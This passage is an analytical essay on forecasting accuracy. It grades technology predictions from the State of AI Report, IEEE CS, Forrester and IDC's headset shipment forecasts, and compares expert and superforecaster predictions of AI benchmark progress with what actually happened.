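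Zvi Mowshowitz's *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), an outside review by a writer who covers AI weekly, calls the previous year's self-grading "tough but fair". The report had given itself five out of ten, and Mowshowitz thought it could have got away with claiming seven. His review lists two predictions as "No" that the scorecard now marks as partial, one on the EU's AI law and one on foreign investment in an American lab. Giving half credit for partial predictions raises that year's score from 50% to 60%.

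Other predictions were hard for anyone to grade. In October 2025, the report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections in the US. Its next edition came out on 8 October 2026, weeks before election day. Opposition had become a campaign issue, but its effect on the results was unknown, so the report gave the prediction a partial grade. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes this prediction anyway. One of the two hits from 2025 required a lab to release its models openly "to win over the current US administration", which is a claim about motive. The new list for 2027 ranges from a clear prediction, that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, to one that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition.

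### How hard the predictions were

Even perfect grading would not show how skilled the predictions were, because the report's forecasters chose their own questions and gave no probabilities. At least five predictions forecast little or no change, including that Nvidia would stay dominant in AI chips and that global AI governance would make limited progress, although the report says most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen. Four of those five were hits and one was a partial. The other 64 have a strict hit rate of 45%, and nobody recorded how likely most of them looked at the time.

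The 2025 list is an exception, because Mowshowitz asked two AI models for odds when it came out. The odds from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro implied that about three of the ten predictions would come true. Two did, which is close to what an informed outsider would have expected, although 20% is well below the earlier 53%. The drop may be mainly due to harder questions.

Odds also allow Brier scores to be calculated, where lower is better. If partials count as No, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.16 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 0.13, while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster who relied on the report's earlier record and gave each prediction a 53% chance would have scored 0.27. Ten questions are far too few to rank the models, and Mowshowitz's copy of one prediction is worded differently from the scorecard's. Still, the comparison shows that readers can learn much more from a list when someone writes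 down probabilities at the start.

### Letter grades from the IEEE Computer Society

The IEEE Computer Society, an association for computing professionals, predicts each year how about ten to twenty technologies will fare, and its committee later gives the list an overall letter grade. The 2017 list got an A−. *IEEE CS Grades 2018 Technology Predictions* (2018) reported a B, and the IEEE Computer Society (2019) reported another B. The grade was B− for both 2020 and 2021, and B/C for 2022, when the IEEE Computer Society (2022) put much of the blame on non-fungible tokens (tradable certificates of ownership for digital items). It rose to A/B for 2023 and A for 2024.

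The committee members who made the predictions grade them individually, then use the averages as the basis for a discussion that settles the final grade, so these grades are not hit rates. It's often unclear whether they are grading the forecast or the technology. In 2018 their only A+ went to internet-connected industrial equipment because its adoption "surpassed expectations", but when a technology does better than forecast, the forecast was wrong.

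*Scorecard for IEEE CS 2021 Tech Predictions* (2021) allows a better test because it lists the predicted and final ranks of twelve technologies. Remote-working tools came first, as predicted. But advanced cyberweapons and machine learning for manufacturing, which the committee had ranked in the bottom two places, tied for fourth, and safety for autonomous systems fell from joint first to seventh. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is a rough estimate because it covers only twelve technologies, but it suggests that the predicted order was nearly useless, which the B− does not reflect.

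The later improvement may be partly due to a change of method. *Global Scientists and Engineers Rank 2023 Technology Trend Predictions* (2023) announces a "more rigorous overall grading" in the same year that the grade rose. The A for 2024 is based on a finding in *Success in the Rear View* (2024) that the committee's first and second assessments differed by less than one standard deviation for 20 of 21 technologies. The second assessment came out in early October, so it did not cover the full year. The comparison also measures whether the committee changed its mind, rather than whether it was right. If the standard deviation is the spread of members' opinions, which the society uses elsewhere as its measure of confidence, an A is easier to earn when members disagree more at the start.

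The scorecards show the direction of some errors, which a hit rate cannot. In 2018 the committee said it had predicted augmented and virtual reality too early, and in 2024 the metaverse again fell short on technical progress and adoption. In 2023, as generative AI spread, artificial general intelligence exceeded the committee's original expectations by more than any other technology. This fits the claim that forecasters expect too much of devices and too little of AI, but the committee had also been "overly optimistic" in 2018 about using AI in cybersecurity, and in 2021 it saw little progress towards AI that people can trust and understand.

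An outsider could not have graded most of these lists. In *Technology Predictions 2025*, Abedi, Amin and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a grade of A/B for likely success and wrote that they "will provide autonomous, highly specialized solutions" for finance, manufacturing and retail. That wording sets no threshold for adoption, so one company using one agent might be enough to satisfy it, or it might take thousands.

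### Forrester's selected hits and misses

Forrester, a research firm that sells advice to businesses, makes more definite predictions but publishes only a selection of the results. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) lists four hits and two misses, which it calls "some" of the firm's predictions. Readers don't know how many predictions Forrester left out, so the 67% hit rate doesn't show how accurate the full set was. The review also came out before the end of the year. It counts the prediction that TikTok would be neither banned nor sold in the US in 2025 as a hit, while reporting that a sale was in the works.

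The easiest prediction for outsiders to check was that Starlink, the satellite internet service, would double its subscribers to six million. According to the company, it passed that number by early June. Forrester calls the prediction a "bold call", but Starlink had also doubled its subscribers the year before, so assuming the same growth rate would have led to the same forecast.

Other verdicts depend on Forrester's own data or judgement. It predicted that fewer than 20% of companies would bet on "product-led growth", in which the product itself attracts customers. Its own marketing survey put the figure at 13%, a clear result but one that only Forrester could produce. It also predicted that three out of four companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. As evidence, it cites an MIT report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI got no return, and estimates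 that investments in agents are "in the same ballpark". Neither figure measures what share of the companies that tried to build such systems themselves failed.

The two misses are more convincing, partly because Forrester had little reason to invent them. It expected large cloud companies to miss their emissions goals but still improve on the previous year, and marked the whole prediction wrong because emissions did not fall. It also expected "thirty percent more" heads of IT to take charge of their companies' chief data officers. The share started at 39%, so that could mean 51% or 69%, but it fell, and the prediction failed on either reading. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expects companies to delay 25% of their AI spending into 2027. This will be harder to check, because a grader would need to know how much companies had planned to spend in 2026 and why they spent less.

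## Sales forecasts for consumer devices compared with shipments

Sales forecasts are better than yearly prediction lists for testing whether forecasters expect too much of consumer devices, because a sales figure can be too low as well as too high. Since 2016, the American market research firm IDC has published sales forecasts for virtual reality (VR) headsets, which replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated one, and augmented reality (AR) headsets, which add images to the wearer's view. IDC also reports how many headsets later shipped.

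IDC's first forecast was close. IDC (2016) expected 9.6 million VR headsets to ship that year, and the later figure, published in Display Daily, was 9.2 million. Most forecasts since then have been much too high. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high, and the last column shows how a no-change baseline, which repeats the previous year's figure, would have done.

| Year | Forecast made in | Forecast (millions) | IDC's later figure (millions) | Forecast ÷ outcome | No change ÷ outcome |
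|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, VR only | April 2016 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 2017 | September 2017 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| 2018 | March 2018 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| 2019 | March 2019 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| 2020 | March 2020 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| 2021 | June 2021 | 28.9% growth, VR only | 92.1% growth | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 2022 | March 2022 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 1.87 | 1.27 |
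| 2023 | March 2023 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| 2024 | March 2024 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 1.31 | 0.91 |

Some of these figures come from applying IDC's growth rates to an earlier year's total. Eight of the nine forecasts were too high, and the median forecast was 50% above the outcome. The no-change baseline was closer in seven of the nine years. IDC's forecasts were closer in 2021 and in 2016, when several major headsets had just come out and 2015 sales were no guide.

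Most of the misses were forecasts of a recovery or surge that did not happen. In September 2017, IDC's *Virtual reality headsets expected to drive near-term growth* (2017) was still forecasting a rise for that year, but shipments fell. IDC's *Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018* (2018) then forecast growth of 48.5%, but shipments fell by about 30%, to Display Daily's figure of 5.9 million. For 2019, IDC's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality Headsets Poised for Significant Growth* (2019) forecast growth of 54.1%, but shipments hardly changed. For 2020, IDC expected a rise of 23.6%, and shipments again hardly changed.

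The exception came during the pandemic. IDC's *Facebook Leads the VR Headset Market in Q1 2021* allowed for component shortages in its forecast, and the market nearly doubled. IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* then forecast about 16.5 million headsets for 2022, almost exactly 2021's shipments plus another increase of the same size, but only 8.8 million shipped. IDC called the decline "not completely unexpected", but Wood (2023), in *VR headset shipments fell further than expected last year*, points out that IDC had not expected it a year earlier.

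Two more forecasts were too high. IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023* (2023) forecast 14% growth for 2023, but shipments fell by 23.5%. IDC (2024) then expected "a year of recovery" with 44.2% growth, but IDC (2025) later put actual growth at 10%.

These forecasts all looked less than a full twelve months ahead. A December 2022 forecast that did look that far ahead was less accurate. IDC (2022) forecast growth that implied shipments of 12.8 million headsets in 2023, 1.9 times the actual total of about 6.7 million, while the March 2023 forecast was 1.5 times the actual total. On 18 December 2023, IDC still expected 8.1 million for the year.

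### Forecasts four to five years ahead

The famous failures are longer forecasts, and these were wrong by a factor of about ten.

| Forecast made in | For | Forecast (millions) | IDC's later figure (millions) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2020 | over 110 | 5.8 | 19 |
| March 2017 | 2021 | 99.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| March 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| March 2019 | 2023 | 68.6 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
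| March 2020 | 2024 | 76.7 | 7.4 | 10.4 |

These errors look like a different kind of mistake from the one-year errors, but they may be the same mistake repeated. If a firm forecasts yearly growth of $g_f$ and the market grows by $g_a$, then after $n$ years

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{outcome}} = \left(\frac{1+g_f}{1+g_a}\right)^n$$

IDC's *Worldwide augmented and virtual reality headset market expected to grow* (2017) forecast growth of 58% a year for five years, but actual growth was about 2% a year. The error grew by a factor of about 1.55 each year, close to the median one-year error of 1.5, and reached a factor of 8.9 after five years.

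The worst forecast, from 2016, also assumed that AR headsets would become popular. According to ARN, they made up 45.6 million of the headsets expected for 2020. IDC had expected 400,000 AR headsets to ship in 2016 but recorded only about 162,000, so its forecast for the first year was already about 2.5 times actual shipments.

IDC has since lowered its forecasts, but they have still been too high. In March 2022 it expected more than 50 million headsets to ship in 2026, and nine months later it cut that to 35.1 million. About 2.4 million shipped in the first half of 2026. In March 2025 it forecast growth of 87% for 2026, but IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* (2026) puts that growth at 9.5%.

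### How reliable the shipment figures are

The outcomes IDC reports are also estimates, because most manufacturers don't publish unit sales. AppleInsider found that both IDC and its rival Gartner had badly misjudged Mac sales in a quarter for which Apple published the actual number.

Research firms can disagree even on whether headset shipments rose or fell. Omdia, another research firm, found that shipments of headsets and display glasses fell by 38.7% in the first half of 2026, to 1.9 million (Sellers, 2026, *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026*). IDC's figures for what seems to be much the same category imply a rise of about 39%, to 2.4 million. The two firms' figures for the first half of 2025 must differ by a factor of nearly two. That gap is far too small to explain a tenfold error, but it is as large as most of the one-year errors above. IDC did at least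 use its own tracker for both the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Apple's Vision Pro

Forecasts for the Vision Pro, a $3,500 headset that Apple began selling in early 2024, were too high by different amounts. IDC estimates that Apple shipped 390,000 in 2024, as quoted in Slashdot's *IDC Estimates Apple Shipped Just 45,000 Vision Pros Last Quarter*. Apple's early internal target was a million in the first twelve months, about 2.6 times IDC's estimate. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted in Fortune (2024), put the market consensus at 700,000 to 800,000, which was 1.8 to 2.1 times IDC's estimate.

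A nearly perfect forecast was public by July 2023, when the Irish Times' *Apple’s plans for production of Vision Pro headset* (2023) reported that Apple and its manufacturer were preparing to make fewer than 400,000 in 2024. Production plans are partly self-fulfilling, since a company can't sell headsets it hasn't built. They can also mislead, as when two suppliers said Apple had ordered parts for only 130,000 to 150,000 units in the first year. Still, analysts who expected 700,000 or more must have either missed the report or assumed that Apple would raise production.

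### Devices that beat their forecasts

IDC underestimated early tablet sales. It forecast 53.5 million for 2011 and raised that to 62.5 million in September, but the actual total was 70.9 million, according to BetaNews' *You can't trust IDC's 2016 tablet forecast, or any other*. The two forecasts were 75% and 88% of the actual total. During 2012, IDC raised its forecast for 2016 several times, from 221.1 million tablets to 282.7 million. The market was about half that size in 2024, based on figures in IDC (2025). IDC may have extrapolated too far from the unexpectedly strong early sales.

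Camera and audio glasses without displays, such as Meta's Ray-Bans, are the current success. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that 2.7 million shipped in 2024 and about 2.25 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports an even steeper rise, while IDC's figures, which include audio-only glasses, imply growth of about 93%.

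Fast growth in smart glasses doesn't prove that forecasters expected less, and the available IDC forecasts combine the glasses with headsets. In December 2025, *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) forecast that the combined market would grow by 41.6% that year. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) reported actual growth of 44.4% and forecast 33.5% for 2026.

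That forecast now looks too low. Shipments rose by 70.5% in the first half, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026), so growth of about 19% in the second half would be enough to match the forecast for the year. But growth had already slowed to 35.3% in the second quarter, so the forecast may still be close.

IDC once forecast that 76.7 million headsets would ship in 2024. Actual shipments that year were about 10 million, even including glasses.

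### Why the forecasts were too high

Kuo blamed the Vision Pro's weak sales on its price, comfort and lack of key applications, Apple World Today reports. These are good reasons not to buy the headset, but they don't explain why analysts expected people to buy it. The price, for example, was public months before the launch. An explanation of a bad forecast has to identify something that changed after the forecast was made or something the forecasters misjudged.

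Price changes explain some of the misses. IDC blamed rising prices when it cut its headset forecasts in December 2022. Meta raised the price of its Quest headsets in April 2026 because memory chips cost more, and shipments of mixed-reality headsets, which include the Quest, fell by 22.3% in the second quarter. The low price of Meta's Quest 2, which made up 78% of the market in 2021, also helps to explain why IDC's forecast for that year was too low.

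The evidence on manufacturing is mixed. IDC allowed for shortages in 2021 and underestimated the market. In 2026, a memory shortage hurt established products as well. Ubrani and Reith (2026) expect PC shipments to fall by 11.3%, whereas IDC had forecast slight growth a year earlier. That error is large for PCs but small compared with the errors for headsets.

Whether people use a device regularly probably affects its sales more over five years than over one. *China smart glasses shipments surge 87% to 2.46 million in 2025* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that shipments of audio and camera glasses in China rose by 122% in 2025, even though IDC says that the AI features of smart glasses there have not become part of people's routines. People can buy a device before they have a use for it, but they are unlikely to replace one they have stopped wearing. Headset sales fit this explanation, since IDC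 finds that demand has narrowed mainly to gamers.

IDC underestimated tablets, and it forecast declines for headsets in 2025 and PCs in 2026. This is evidence against the suspicion that firms publish large forecasts because they sell, although IDC does sell data to companies in these markets. Apple's target of a million was internal, so it can't have been publicity.

The seller's interest better explains the missed forecast for robotaxis. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in one city. The State of AI Report's prediction about self-driving mileage in 2019 was much more cautious and proved correct, so some outsiders did not share Musk's optimism. However, one company's promise and one correct prediction don't establish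 a pattern.

The best explanation for IDC's headset record is that it relied on products that weren't out yet. It expected "new vendors" to revive the market in 2018, "new entrants" to expand it in 2022, and launches by Apple and others to do so in 2024. In 2025 it recognized that some launches would be late and moved the expected growth to 2026. New products sometimes create a market, as the Quest 2 did, but IDC seems to have assumed they usually would. Experts have also expected too much of technologies other than gadgets, such as green hydrogen and carbon capture.

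### Whether the bias is measured or remembered

IDC's nine headset forecasts show a measured upward bias, but they cover only one firm and one type of product. The forecasts are not independent, and headsets are a popular example partly because they disappointed. Other standard examples, such as 3D televisions and the Humane AI Pin (a wearable AI assistant that its maker discontinued in 2025), are also remembered as failures. No systematic study appears to have compared one-year forecasts with outcomes across consumer devices, so the general claim that forecasters expect too much of consumer hardware rests mostly on remembered failures.

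The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the American industry's trade body, updates its forecasts of shipments to US dealers every January and July, according to its *U.S. Consumer Technology One-Year Industry Forecast* (2026). A researcher could measure the bias in these forecasts by collecting the past January editions and including every device category, even those CTA later dropped. Each forecast $F$ would be compared with an outcome $A$ recorded at a fixed later date, so that revisions don't favour either side. The average of $\ln(F/A)$ would show whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, with a forecast of twice the outcome cancelling out one of half the outcome.

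The study should treat new and established devices separately and compare each forecast with the no-change and trend baselines. It should group errors by year, because a recession or chip shortage can throw off every forecast for that year. Comparing CTA's forecasts with those for the same devices from forecasters with no financial interest in them would show whether being a trade body affects CTA's forecasts. Testing the other half of the claim, that forecasters underestimate AI, would require the same calculation for AI quantities such as revenue, which forecasters have underpredicted.

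## Tournaments and panels in which experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Comparing forecasts of these scores with the results can show whether people underestimate AI. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting website Hypermind with six questions about AI. Two were about the best scores that models would reach by the end of June 2022 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and on MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong American high-school students. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) compares the forecasts with the results.

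| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They still came closer than the no-change baseline on both benchmarks, though only slightly on MATH, where they were off by 37 percentage points and the baseline by 43. They had some reason for caution, because the researchers who created MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and had concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

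The MATH result depended on a single paper, about the Minerva model, which came out one day before the deadline. If it had come out two days later, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have been too high. But the timing doesn't explain the whole error, because the same forecasters expected models to reach 52% by 2025, and models reached 50% three years early.

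Steinhardt had expected even less progress. When he saw the forecast for 2025, he doubted his own range would have included 50%. In mid-2022 he published new forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below what he expected, and the MMLU result at the 66th, slightly above. This is one person and two questions, but it shows that a forecaster can correct for a surprise within a year.

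### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus, which offered prize money for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. Prieto used Metaculus's aggregate forecast, which combines its users' predictions, as it stood when each question closed.

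To test for bias, Prieto calculated how much of each forecast's probability lay below the actual outcome. If $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution that forecasters gave for question $i$, and $y_i$ is the outcome, this is

$$u_i = F_i(y_i)$$

A $u_i$ of 0.9 means that forecasters put 90% of their probability on slower progress than occurred. If forecasts are well calibrated, the values of $u_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

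Across all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no sign of overall bias, but errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers on particular AI topics. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though that error was small enough that it could have been chance.

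Prieto doubts that the evidence shows AI doing surprisingly well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. One of the computing measures covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had none of the graphics chips used for AI. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards.

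The forecasts were not very accurate either. On Metaculus' log score for quantities, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero, and higher is better. The average score in this tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or lower. The questions may have been unusually hard, or forecasters may have been less careful with them.

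Some of the forecasts were much too confident. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. With good calibration, the outcome would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead scored worse than those less than a year ahead.

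### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The institute wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether people who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views about long-term risk. Forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out.

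By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on MMLU, MATH and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long texts), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

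| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they still gave each outcome a probability below 50%. Better language models helped with all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

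### Two ways to score the Olympiad forecasts

If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to an event that happened, the Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ and the log penalty (the log score with its sign reversed) is $-\ln p$. Lower values are better for both.

| Forecast for Olympiad gold | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
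| Someone answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The two groups' Brier scores were almost equally bad. The score cannot go above 1, so when an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who called it almost impossible scores only slightly worse than one who called it very unlikely. A forecaster who had given the gold medal a one in 10,000 chance would have scored about 1.00, compared with the superforecasters' 0.955. The log penalty for the same forecast would have been 9.21.

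The difference between two forecasters' log penalties depends on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their penalties differed by 1.32, the natural logarithm of that ratio. The ratio matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event, because a chance of one in 12 may justify preparations that a chance of one in 43 does not. The log score is therefore better at separating forecasters who took a rare but important AI advance seriously from those who dismissed it, but one question can dominate a forecaster's total.

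One event isn't enough to show under either rule that 2.3% was unreasonable, so the case against the superforecasters also depends on the low probabilities they gave the other three results.

### Accuracy beyond AI

On the full set of 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

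Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both baselines do well on such questions. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues".

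Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median expert expected 600,000, but they removed 10,000.

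The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, so their better AI forecasts are only weak evidence that experts forecast technology better in general. They may just expect faster progress in whatever they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate only in fields that are moving fast.

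Discussion appears to have made the experts' forecasts of AI training costs less accurate. Tournament participants forecast the cost of the most expensive training run by 2030, and Ajeya reports that both experts and superforecasters predicted only about $100 million to $180 million. In a comment on Ajeya's essay, Lukas Finnveden notes that the experts started much higher and lowered their forecasts after talking to other participants. Some participants had argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that cheaper computing would offset the growth of models. Ajeya expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025, and the State of AI Report now treats that threshold as passed.

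The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these 38 questions is therefore little help in deciding whose view of the distant future to trust. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

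### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people about AI roughly every month. The institute plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public as panelists. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

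Each survey has five or six questions. For quantities, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. They also explain their reasoning. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part, with further prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

People who expect rapid progress might be more willing to join such a panel. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Reweighting the responses to match the invited group barely changed the results.

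Several of the panel's forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Most of the outcomes below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast for | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | End of 2025 | 31% (experts) | 40% |
| FrontierMath score | End of 2027 | 55% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
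| FrontierMath score | End of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd, a panel member, argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so his comparison is not a full assessment of the panel's accuracy. But he also reports that his own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low, even though they were higher than most.

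#### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When the panel first answered, in the summer of 2025, the best model had solved 19% of them. The experts' forecast for the end of that year was somewhat too low, though the actual score of 40% fell within the median expert's range of 23% to 41%.

The longer-term forecasts were too low. The corresponding range was 38% to 70% for the end of 2027 and 52% to 93% for 2030, but the best score was already above both ranges by September 2026. Superforecasters made similar forecasts to the experts, while the public expected only 50% by 2030.

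Some forecasters' written explanations show where they went wrong. One panelist doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires creativity that does not come from patterns in language. Others thought the fastest progress was over. Looking at earlier benchmarks worked better. One panelist noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and thought FrontierMath might similarly reach 70–80% or more by 2028, but even this forecast was too slow. Todd finds that almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would also begin to solve open problems in mathematics.

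#### Programming

The panel's clearest year-ahead test is its 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests models on difficult programming problems, because panelists made that forecast in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

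A reader noted in a comment on the institute's article that the hard set had only 15 problems. The best models at the time of the question had each solved a different one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had in effect predicted that the best model would solve two. Solving five out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 62% for the true success rate, so the jump is poor evidence of how much the models had improved at programming. The experts were still wrong about the score, which they had been asked to predict, and they should have given much wider ranges for such a small test.

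#### Time horizons

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it on software tasks. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon that any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

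On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that experts had expected by December had occurred in under three weeks, though that result alone did not exceed their forecast. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

The experts' short-term and long-term forecasts were also hard to reconcile. The growth they predicted, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, would mean doubling about every seven months. But the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years after 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. Medians of different questions need not agree exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many experts were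 not applying the same view of progress to both questions. Comparing a panel's short-term and long-term forecasts can reveal such a problem years before the long-term ones resolve.

#### Revenue and use at work

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2026 about five months early. Unless revenue falls, the ratio of forecast to outcome will be no higher than 0.9, whereas the median ratio for IDC's headset forecasts was 1.5. Some forecasts of AI revenue were higher, including Todd's own median of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year, which he thinks may prove too high.

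The panelists also appear to have underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, possibly because the survey gave them too low a starting figure. Most expected about 4%, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The survey had told them that the share in late 2024 was 2%, but the paper behind that estimate was later revised, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for the same period. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by about 40%, and the panelists overestimated its growth by forecasting that it would double.

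Todd also says most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now. The panel most clearly underestimated what AI models can do and how much money their makers earn.

#### How the panel has changed its mind

By the spring of 2026, panelists had raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040. The institute uses a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, and the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on the eight-hour time horizon. The institute considers the impact question too subjective to resolve, so the ratings can't be used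 to judge whether the panel has become more accurate.

### Predicted votes that looked like probabilities

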